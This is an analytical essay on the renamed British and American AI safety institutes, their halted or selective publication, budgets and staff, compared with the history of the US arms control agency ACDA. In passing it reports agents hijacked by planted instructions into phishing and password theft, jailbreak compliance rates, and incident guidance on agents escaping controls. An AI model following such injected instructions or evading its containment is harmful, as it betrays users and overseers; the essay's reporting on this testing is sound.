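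The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the administration's only on-the-record comment, a White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

The security argument has some merit. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and a developer can train its next model on published test questions. But testers can usually withhold the questions and the dangerous details and still publish the results, as the center regularly did before June. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported in general terms how a Chinese model compared with American ones on hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and concluded that it was the best model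 yet from a Chinese developer but behind the leading American models.

Even before the June halt, the public saw only a small part of the center's work. The center said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported, but it had published far fewer. Its best-known reports of 2025 and early 2026 were about Chinese models.

The center still published some findings. On 23 July, about six weeks after the Journal's story, it and the British institute released results for Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had asked the model to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the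 whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a second test, it failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The report is useful and warns plainly about its limits, such as the lack of anyone defending the simulated network. But it also suited the administration, because it found a Chinese model well behind its American rivals. It gives the American models' results without naming the models. The most likely explanation is that officials were deciding case by case what the center could publish. If so, the center's public record has the same weakness as ACDA's in the 1980s, which contained a great deal about Soviet violations and little about the drawbacks of American weapons.

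Some results now reach the public through companies. In late October Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, released a set of 600 chemistry questions built with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on it. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. It's good that these results were published, but Scale, unlike a public agency, has customers among the companies whose models it tested.

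The center has kept publishing guidance, such as October's incident practices and NIST's uplift draft, but this guidance explains how to run tests and doesn't include which companies' models failed them.

### Questions from Congress

The first objection came from the president's party. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that the center's open work had helped American researchers and warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Budd supported the June executive order, which also let the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers, and his request would have left the order intact.

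According to a 3 August letter from five Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Commerce told Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, citing an undisclosed security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut the models down worldwide. Officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. The senators asked who judges such risks, by what standards, and what part the center plays. A published assessment could have answered some of these questions, and without one customers couldn't tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or an overreaction.

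In a letter to Lutnick of 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked more directly for the specific reasons for the changes of director, the missing documents on testing agreements and the block on publication (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 had told the center to study this and publish "as appropriate", which gives officials a lot of discretion. The Kimi K3 assessment dealt only with hacking. Khanna weakened his case a little by writing that the White House had ousted Fall, since the department said Fall had resigned from a temporary post.

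Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September, but members of the minority party generally can't force anyone to reply. Democrats will gain subpoena power in January 2027, when they take over the committees. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate. The center's unpublished reports would be an obvious request, but Congress could receive them in confidence and the public might learn nothing.

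### Appointments and publication in Britain

The British institute's director is a civil servant. A 2010 act requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, with exceptions for some temporary appointments. Ministers can take an interest in senior posts but don't normally choose the successful candidate. A technology secretary would therefore find it hard to reject that candidate openly because of a former employer, as the White House reportedly did with Burns, but the department could more easily move an inconvenient director quietly to another job.

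Britain has also relied on a temporary head, the former GCHQ official who became interim director in September 2025, but its institute kept publishing. That December it released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The lack of a permanent director is a handicap, but it probably doesn't explain the American center's silence, which began while Fall was still in charge.

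In July 2026 the British institute, AISI, published hacking results for two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, along with some figures from its internal testing in 2025. It promised to test Kimi K3 in the same way once the developer released the weights. Because the weights of these Chinese models were published, the institute needed no company's permission to test them. Its findings on unreleased American models often appear in the developers' documents, as they did for GPT-5.6 and Mythos. A developer that gives voluntary access has some influence over what the institute publishes, if only because it could refuse access next time.

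No law obliges the British institute to publish either. A minister could order the same halt that American officials ordered in June, and the institute would have no legal ground to refuse. Joint work may give both bodies some protection, because once two governments have tested the same model, neither can be sure of keeping the results quiet by silencing its own staff. The Kimi K3 assessment is the clearest case of the American center publishing a model's results after being ordered to stop.

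## The shift from safety to security and competitiveness

In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly measured how well a Chinese model could break into a computer network. Their governments had founded them to work on "AI safety", which in 2023 also covered biased answers, faked images and harm to democracy. Their work has narrowed since then, but their new names explain less of this change than one might expect.

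A government can change three things about an AI safety institute: its name, the risks its staff study, and the people the work is meant to help. A change in who benefits is the hardest to see, because the same test can serve different people. Suppose testers find that a model is good at breaking into hospital networks. If they publish a warning, hospitals can protect themselves. If they tell only the security services, those services learn what an enemy could do with the model, and perhaps what they could do with it themselves. If the model is foreign, the result also helps domestic companies sell their own models.

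### The British announcement of February 2025

When the UK government renamed its institute, its press release gave four examples of the risks the institute would work on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. The institute was already testing for the first two, and the main additions were fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would look for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

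The government dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work, and Peter Kyle described the change in two ways on 24 February. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on" such issues, which his department was handling elsewhere. This reads like a decision to stop something. His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), reads like a description of what the staff were already doing. In it, he said the team's work "doesn't centre on" these issues and that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had.

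In both the letter and the statement, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of danger "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. Many of those who had campaigned for a safety institute worried about this risk most, and because the press release left it out, they could easily have concluded that the institute had stopped working on it. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer had published the weights.

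The government said in a press release that the change would benefit the public and the security services, and help the economy grow. The release also announced a partnership with Anthropic to find uses for AI in public services and science. The Sovereign AI unit, another part of DSIT, negotiated the partnership, so the institute was not making deals with a company it tested, although its parent department was.

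Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization that is often critical of the industry, had a similar concern. She welcomed signs that the British institute might examine military uses of AI, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear systems that were not ready. She argued that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from a model and that such weaknesses are hard to patch. She therefore wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

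Khlaaf's main objection was that the institute might do the security work badly, not that it had stopped looking at bias. The institute doesn't approve systems for military use, so the practical danger is that a ministry will treat a limited test as an approval.

### The American statement of June 2025

Unlike Kyle, who presented his change as continuity, Howard Lutnick presented his as a reform. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then gave the renamed center six tasks, most of them about national security.

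The center would still write guidelines and test models for dangerous abilities. Now it would also compare American and adversary AI, and study how widely people were adopting foreign systems and who was ahead in the international competition. Lutnick also wanted the center to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. He didn't mention bias, privacy or the effects of AI on society.

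He also told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Asking for evidence is reasonable, but a testing institute exists partly to look for dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. A strict reading would have ruled out much of the work on models that deceive their testers or resist control. The restriction seems to have mattered little. When the center issued guidance in October 2026 on agents that escape their controls, it could point to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as evidence of the risk.

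Paulo Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, read the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". His reading fairly describes whom Lutnick wanted to help, but it is less accurate about what the center tests for, which still includes serious risks such as biological weapons.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the list of tasks longer. Justin Curl, who catalogued the plan's recommendations by agency, lists these among the center's:

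- Test advanced models for national security risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks.
- Check Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.
- Look for security flaws and foreign influence where American infrastructure uses adversaries' AI.
- Publish guidelines that other agencies can use to run their own evaluations, and hold regular meetings on the subject.
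- Help write security standards for data centers and prepare incident response teams for AI.

Under the plan, security agencies would get threat assessments, other agencies would get help with buying and testing AI, and American companies would get official comparisons with their Chinese rivals. The public might benefit from all of this, but mostly indirectly. The law firm Steptoe noted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that if the center's evaluations exposed risks covered by existing rules, they might also prompt regulators to act.

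### What the institutes studied before 2025

In both countries, the institutes' early plans were broader than their early tests. When the British government set up its institute in November 2023, it listed societal impacts, such as biased outputs, privacy harms and damage to democracy, as one area for evaluation. Early in 2024 the institute described a test of whether a language model gave different career advice to teenagers with richer and poorer parents.

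But its best-known evaluations, which the two institutes ran jointly in late 2024, examined biology, hacking, and the ability of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 to write software and do AI research. The institutes tested the models before or around their release, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Neither evaluation had a section on bias. In November 2024 the American institute also formed a task force with defense, energy and homeland security officials to test models for national security risks. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said at the renaming that its focus "from the start has been on security", and the published tests largely support his claim.

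In the United States, much of the work on bias was to come from the consortium that NIST had formed around the institute. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the consortium's members had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". Members were instead to prioritize economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias". The instructions also dropped an earlier request for tools to detect discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth. These changes came about three months before Lutnick renamed the institute, so the new name was a late sign of the shift.

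The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, but it too later dropped "safety" from its name. By 2026, NIST was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science and describing its advice on how to measure AI systems. The work seems much the same, and a neutral name may have made it easier for governments with different views on safety to remain members.

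### The American reports on Chinese models

The center's first major report under its new name came out on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

Some of the findings would help almost anyone choosing a model. The testers planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American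 models.

Lutnick used the report to promote American products. He called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". A test can be technically sound and also serve as advertising, but a secretary who has made that claim may find it awkward to publish a result that contradicts it.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released in May 2026, found that DeepSeek's new model cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 report had found DeepSeek more expensive. The center's staff had committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so they could not pick only tests on which American models did well.

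To combine the benchmarks, the center borrowed a method from school examinations. It gave each model an ability score, θ, and each question a difficulty score, δ, and assumed that the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. On the scale the center published, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means that GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were more than ten times as high.

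The center estimated from these scores that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. The estimate gave five subjects equal weight. DeepSeek was close to the best models in mathematics but solved only 32 percent of the hacking tasks, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. An estimate based mainly on mathematics would have shown a much smaller gap.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the center "likely has its own political agenda". The Decoder read the center's chart as showing a widening gap, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The center itself wrote only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, which is less than the chart seemed to show.

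British testers reached a less comfortable conclusion in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. They found that the best Chinese models with published weights performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The two institutes used different tasks and compared different models, so both could be right. A second government's measurement is still useful, particularly when that government's companies are not the main competitors.

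The center's work on censorship oddly continues the older interest in bias, since slanted political answers are the kind of societal harm that the 2023 agenda included. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, NIST reported that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7 percent in English. The center tested American models on the same questions for comparison, but it has not published a similar study of any slants in American models.

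### Guidance on agents that act on their own

The center's October 2026 guidance on AI incidents suggests that it has not given up safety for competition with China. The NSA (2026), one of the center's partners, gives examples of such incidents: an agent might get around restrictions to reach systems it has no permission to use, move sensitive data, or exploit a software flaw to gain access.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies' ten practices follow the usual sequence for handling a cyberattack: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They include checking that an AI agent is contained before it resumes work. The agencies adapted procedures designed for human intruders to AI systems that may cause the same damage without an intruder.

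This is the problem that safety researchers call loss of control. The guidance came out of the Action Plan's request to prepare incident teams for AI, which Cybersecurity Dive described in 2025 as a cybersecurity measure. A related NIST report, described in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. A security task has therefore allowed officials to work on one of the main safety concerns of 2023, with the NSA's name attached.

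### British work after the new name

The institute has kept fairly well to Kyle's promise that its work wouldn't change. In May 2025, three months after he made it, the institute published a research agenda that covered hacking, weapons-related science and the new subject of criminal misuse. It also covered autonomous AI systems, society's resilience, and AI's influence on people's beliefs and emotions.

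The institute then put money into alignment, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities, and the fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. Alignment has no obvious connection with crime or foreign enemies, so a narrow security agency would probably have left it to others. But the contributors include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the institute was taking research money from companies whose models it tests, which is the kind of industry partnership Khlaaf wanted kept apart from evaluation.

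The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 was similarly broad and included two subjects outside Kyle's four examples. It reported that models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. It also reported that about a third of the British public surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

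His instruction to test models from everywhere led directly to the July 2026 studies of Chinese models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American testers concluded Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The finding matters to businesses as well as the security services.

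The criminal misuse team is harder to judge from outside. Much of its best work may never be public, because an account of how offenders get around a model's safeguards would help other offenders.

| Subject | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| AI acting outside human control | Kept, with new funding for alignment | Kept in practice, through the incident guidance |
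| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Dropped |
| AI-generated content | Narrowed to crime, such as child abuse images | Dropped from its duties |
| Emotional and political influence on users | Kept | Limited to foreign influence and censorship |
| Chinese models | Added in 2025 | Main subject of its published evaluations |
| Foreign rules on American AI | Never a task | Added in 2025 |

Work on bias is therefore the clearest loss in both countries. Kyle told Onwurah that DSIT was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which helps organizations check that AI systems are fit for use. But the challenge was a competition for small grants, which could support good research but not replace a permanent team that can test a new model before millions of people use it.

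### The case for calling it security

Supporters of a security mission can argue that it protects an institute during periods when politicians aren't worried about AI. This argument depends on four premises, some stronger than others.

An institute seems to need somebody in government who wants its results even when voters have lost interest. The American institute's survival in 2025 is an example.

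The next premise is that security agencies are a steady customer. They are probably more reliable than public opinion, but their funding and interest can also decline. Hackers and hostile governments keep working whether or not AI is in the news, so somebody will always need to know what the latest models can do. However, American defense spending fell by roughly a third after inflation between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, because the main enemy had disappeared.

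The supporters' argument also depends on politicians of different parties backing security work, and there is good evidence that they will. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote in its commentary on the Action Plan that guarding against AI-assisted weapons "should be a bipartisan priority". The free-market R Street Institute, in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, also supported government evaluation of these risks. Before the plan appeared, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2025) had advised the government to concentrate its expertise in areas where it has an advantage over the market, and listed national security as the first of these.

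Congress has also shown interest in such work. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. The chairmen compared the models to the Huawei equipment that American networks later had to remove at great expense. The investigators found that these models are already widely used and may behave in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". A center that can find hidden behavior should be able to justify its budget to these members easily.

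The last premise is that the most important safety research also counts as security research. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued this about interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and the group called this a serious national security risk because the armed forces may rely on such models. The incident guidance and the Alignment Project also support the premise. It doesn't hold for research on bias or on most harms that don't involve an attacker.

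If all four premises hold, an institute can keep its testers and computers while public concern is low, then return to a longer list of risks when concern rises again. People who can test a model's hacking ability can probably learn to test other abilities, but an institute that has let go of its specialists on discrimination will have to find new ones.

### The case against

Critics of the security mission can reply that it leaves out harms that no attacker causes. Security specialists look for an attacker, a target and a weakness. Someone becoming dependent on a chatbot over several months doesn't fit that pattern, even if the same thing happens to millions of people.

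This could hurt the institute as well as the public. Concern about each AI risk rises and falls separately, so people may stop thinking about biological weapons while they are angry about something else. In September 2025, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children. The American center had published nothing comparable. If voters want the government to investigate that during the next lull, a center that works only on hackers and China will have little to offer them, while the British institute would have its survey on emotional support.

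A testing institute that depends on the security agencies as its one customer could lose the work to them. The more they value model testing, the more reason they have to do it themselves, and Trump's order of June 2026 has already given the NSA a leading role. The agencies also tend to want results kept secret, as the halt to the center's reports that month showed. An intelligence agency may sometimes prefer to leave a flaw open because its own hackers can use it, while an institute that works for the public should nearly always want the flaw fixed.

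Competitiveness is a worse basis for such a body than security, because officials whose job is to promote American AI have a reason to be disappointed when a dangerous model is American. Security officials want to know about the danger regardless of who made the model. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report suggests that the center's staff resisted this pressure when assessing cost. A harder test would be publishing, under the center's own name, that a leading American model had failed on safety.

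On balance, the security mission probably helps an institute stay open and keep its technical staff. Comparing Britain with the United States suggests that the shift does damage mostly by changing who benefits from the institute's work. Britain adopted the word "security" but kept a fairly wide range of research and continued to publish it. The United States chose "standards and innovation", told its center to help American industry, and lost more.

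### ACDA's new work in the 1990s

ACDA also tried to adapt after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, when missile talks with Moscow, the work it was best known for, no longer seemed so urgent. Nonproliferation, which the agency had worked on since the 1960s, became a much larger part of its job, as did chemical weapons and the proposed ban on nuclear tests. The 1994 act wrote the emphasis on nonproliferation into law.

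The agency's new work included the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it permanently or for a limited time. John Holum wrote in *Arms Control Reorganization, Then and Now* that after a limited extension, renewing the treaty again would have required a consensus nobody could have reached. The members made it permanent. As part of the bargain, the five recognized nuclear powers repeated their promise to negotiate toward eliminating their weapons, so the agency's older work on disarmament helped it secure the extension.

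None of this persuaded Jesse Helms, who still dismissed ACDA as a Cold War relic. Ten years later, Condoleezza Rice made the argument more politely to justify merging the bureaus that had inherited ACDA's work. She said the spread of weapons to terrorists and smugglers had been "barely imaginable" when her predecessors designed the bureaus. Holum, who had helped design them, replied that those dangers had been central to the designers' thinking.

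ACDA's new mission may have failed to protect it because Helms objected more to the agency's methods than to its subject. He distrusted treaties, and the agency had moved from treaties about missiles to treaties about chemical weapons and nuclear tests. An AI institute could make the same mistake by switching from testing for bias to testing for hacking. Opponents who object to it because its tests delay new products won't be won over if the delays continue.

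ACDA also faced competition for its new mission, because nonproliferation mattered more after the Cold War and so became more attractive to the State Department. The department could accept everything Holum said about the importance of the work and still conclude that it should do the work itself. The NSA could likewise agree that testing AI models is important and conclude that it should do the testing itself.

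Although "disarmament" must have sounded old-fashioned by 1995, renaming ACDA would hardly have changed Helms's mind about treaties, because he knew what the agency did.

The State Department's 2005 reorganization is better evidence for choosing a mission that powerful people like. According to Holum, the department's inspector general had also recommended abolishing the small Verification and Compliance Bureau, which judged whether other countries were keeping their agreements. The arms control bureau lost its separate existence, but Rice's plan left the verification bureau alone, which Holum presumed was because conservatives in Congress were so fond of it. Its survival didn't prevent the five-year gap in the annual compliance reports, however.

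## Budgets and specialist staff

Nobody at ACDA lost a job in the 1999 merger, but by 2013 John Holum, the agency's last director, thought its technical expertise was "rapidly disappearing". Some specialists had retired, others had left in frustration, and the State Department had been slow to replace them. An institution can lose much of its expertise this way while its organization chart stays the same, and the loss can go unnoticed because resignations, unlike closures and name changes, usually don't make the news.

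### Why specialists leave

Pay is the most obvious reason specialists are hard to keep, and it matters more for the AI institutes than it did for ACDA. An expert on verifying missile treaties could move to a university or a nuclear weapons laboratory, but these rarely paid several times a government salary. Someone who can find dangerous abilities in an AI model can work for the company that built it, which may pay that much.

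At the State Department, promotion was the bigger problem. ACDA's experts were largely civil servants, who often stay in one field for decades, while the department's best jobs tend to go to career diplomats, who change posts every few years. Holum wrote that the department expected its experts to draft talking points and answer questions while diplomats led the negotiations. Diplomats who took the time to master arms control often saw their careers stall too, while colleagues in traditional diplomacy moved up.

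Uncertainty can damage an agency's staffing before a merger happens. Stephen Ledogar, the former ambassador in Geneva, told ADST that the people who left ACDA after the 1994 elections "couldn't see a future" there, and that few outsiders wanted its senior jobs. The people who can most easily find other work usually leave first. Comparing the staff lists from the day before and the day after the merger would not reveal this loss.

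Security clearances make departing staff harder to replace, because a new hire may wait months for access to classified evidence and can do only part of the job until then.

Some knowledge is also held by very few people. ACDA's general counsel's office kept an exhaustive record of past negotiations and knew the terms of every agreement, which matters because disputes over a treaty often depend on what the negotiators meant by a phrase. Thomas Graham, who had been general counsel for many years, told a Senate subcommittee in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (2008) that the general counsel became an associate legal adviser at the State Department in the merger. By 2013, Holum thought the old office probably could not be restored, even if Congress brought the agency back.

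### ACDA's staff and money

ACDA was always small. It had fewer than 200 permanent employees in 1989, and about 200 people moved to the State Department in 1999. The two counts may not cover quite the same people, but they suggest that the end of the Cold War didn't shrink the agency much, although its staff changed more than its headcount did.

ACDA's budget was less stable. Graham said it was cut by 30 percent in 1973, after the Senate complained about the first missile agreements. He recalled that Nixon's press secretary, Ron Ziegler, was by then calling ACDA "a research and staffing agency". In the agency's last years, Congress gave it a little over $40 million a year, or roughly $80 million in today's prices. Some of that money paid for work abroad rather than experts in Washington. Ledogar's whole budget in Geneva came through ACDA, which also looked after the other American arms control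 delegations overseas.

The agency recovered from the 1973 cut. Graham credits Fred Iklé, who was appointed director that year, with restoring it by the middle of the decade. He argued that a later president could rebuild ACDA after an earlier one had neglected it, because its posts and legal powers remained, but that neglect would be much harder to reverse once the State Department had absorbed the work.

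### Combining the bureaus in 2005

The arms control and nonproliferation bureaus created in 1999 lasted six years. In 2004 the State Department's inspector general found unclear lines of authority, unproductive competition between offices and uneven workloads. Holum didn't dispute the findings but called the problems "self-inflicted wounds" and blamed them on how John Bolton had run the bureaus.

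Condoleezza Rice announced the remedy on 29 July 2005. The State Department eliminated both bureaus and combined their work in a new Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose name did not mention arms control. Graham told the senators that the plan behind the 1999 merger "was not to be modified without further legislation", but if the law did require this, nobody enforced it.

Before the change, Holum explained why he expected it to drive experts away. A bureau's rank in the department determines whom its staff meet and whether they lead a discussion or follow it. The number of senior posts determines how far a specialist can rise without leaving the subject. He said that civil service grades in the two bureaus were already falling and that diplomats who worked there were seldom promoted, but he gave no figures for either.

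Senator Daniel Akaka, a Hawaii Democrat whose subcommittee oversaw the federal workforce, held a hearing on the results on 15 May 2008. Graham testified that the reorganization had "subjugated and virtually eliminated arms control". But much of his evidence was about policy, including the American rejection of the treaty limiting missile defenses, the abandonment of a second treaty on long-range missiles, and the decision not to pursue ratification of the nuclear test ban. President George W. Bush and his appointees wanted less arms control and might have made these choices whatever the staff advised, so the choices don't show that the government had lost its expertise.

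In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the reorganization in a report titled *Key Transformation Practices Could Have Helped in Restructuring Arms Control and Nonproliferation Bureaus*. According to Holum, the auditors found that senior officials had designed the change with little or no input from the people doing the work. He thought this showed in how the new offices were organized. Managers had grouped staff by type of weapon, so people pressing one country to give up biological weapons sat with people negotiating worldwide rules against them, although the two jobs have little in common beyond requiring some biology.

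Holum gave his own verdict in 2013, relying partly on a study by Leon Ratz. Ratz wrote that "by most accounts" the department had struggled to keep and recruit technical experts. He blamed the shrinking number of senior posts and the preference for filling them with diplomats.

| Claim | Who made it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Two bureaus became one, with fewer senior posts | Graham and Holum | Documented; the department announced the merger |
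| The most senior official working only on verification fell one rank, to deputy assistant secretary | Holum, drawing on Ratz | Documented; easy to check in a staff directory |
| Specialists had little or no say in the new design | GAO, as reported by Holum | An audit finding, from a body with no stake in the result |
| The department struggled to keep and recruit experts | Ratz | An outside researcher's summary of what others said |
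| Arms control was "virtually eliminated" | Graham, and Dean Rust in almost the same words | Opinion of former ACDA officials |
| Expertise was "rapidly disappearing" | Holum | Opinion of the man who designed the 1999 arrangement |

Only the loss of posts is documented. Specialists very likely left too, because those with no prospect of promotion had good reason to, and former officials who disagreed about the merger agreed that they did. But Holum gave no count of the specialists who left, and he and Graham both had a reason to blame others for the failure of a plan they had negotiated.

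The New START treaty, which Holum himself praised, is the best evidence against the most pessimistic accounts. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, five years after the department combined the bureaus. It limited long-range nuclear weapons and provided for inspections, so the government either still had enough experts or could reassemble them when a president wanted an agreement. However, the negotiators could work from the text and inspection procedures of an earlier treaty, and might have found it harder to start on a new subject.

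The State Department reorganized this work again in 2010, when it moved arms control into the verification bureau and left nonproliferation in its own bureau. In 2025 it put the two back into a single bureau, as part of a reorganization that came with more than 1,300 layoffs across the department. Specialists who had stayed since 1999 had by then worked under four different structures, not counting name changes.

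### What the two AI institutes receive

The official figures are consistent with two published comparisons of the institutes' budgets that seem to conflict. In July 2026 Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American center's, and in November the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

The American center received $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which agencies normally use to improve their computer systems. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million.

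DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on the British institute in the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. A pound was worth about $1.33 in 2026.

| British money | American money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million for 2025–26 (about $88 million) | $15 million, including half the loan | 5.9, close to Transformer's figure |
| £60 million for 2026–27 (about $80 million) | $10 million, appropriation only | 8, the Associated Press's figure |
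| £66 million for 2025–26 (about $88 million) | $10 million, appropriation only | 8.8 |

The last row is the fairest comparison of regular funding, because it covers roughly the same period and excludes money the American center has only borrowed. The British institute has about as much to spend as ACDA had in its last years, and the American center has about an eighth of that. A loan can buy computing time, but it is a poor way to pay permanent staff, whose salaries continue after it runs out. Even the center's regular funding is worth a little less each year, because Congress has not raised it with inflation.

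Larger British figures are easy to mistake for annual budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would get £240 million, which is the total for the four years from April 2026. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which carries a New York Times story from May 2026, cites £360 million in government backing. That can't be an annual budget either, since the planned spending for all five years to March 2030 is £306 million.

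The four-year British settlement cut funding by 9 percent, from £66 million to £60 million, which DSIT described as enough "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2 percent, £60 million in the final year would buy what about £57 million buys in the first. DSIT could still cut further, since it called its figures a guide and said it would move money away from programs that weren't delivering what it expected. Even so, a director can plan further ahead with a flexible four-year figure than with an American appropriation, which Congress has to renew every year.

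The outlook improved in October 2026. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the sum. The effect depends on how many years the money has to last. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year, about 13 times the American appropriation.

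The same announcement included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will need people who understand both AI and biology, as the institute already does. More money doesn't immediately produce more of these people, so one public body may hire from the other.

The institute may also be changing departments. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, said that under Andy Burnham's new government it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. DSIT's other responsibilities would be divided among several departments. The £60 million a year was in DSIT's plans, so after a transfer the institute would depend on its new department to provide the money. It would also be closer to the prime minister, who is a useful ally in a dispute over funding.

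### How many people work there

DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that the British institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff by March 2026. The New York Times put the total at roughly 100 employees, which either leaves out managers and support staff or is slightly too low. Transformer estimated that the institute had more than three times as many staff as the American center. That would put the center at around 30 people if Transformer also assumed a British total of about 100, and possibly more if it used a larger one.

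The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in money, which suggests that the British institute has more to spend on each person's work, including computing time and outside research. Comparing salaries alone would therefore understate its advantage.

The American center narrowly avoided large staff cuts early in Trump's second term. In February 2025, news organizations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Federal workers have weak job protection in their first year or two, and the center was so new that most of its staff would have been on probation. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people, but the threat alone would have given staff a reason to consider other jobs, much as uncertainty did at ACDA after 1994.

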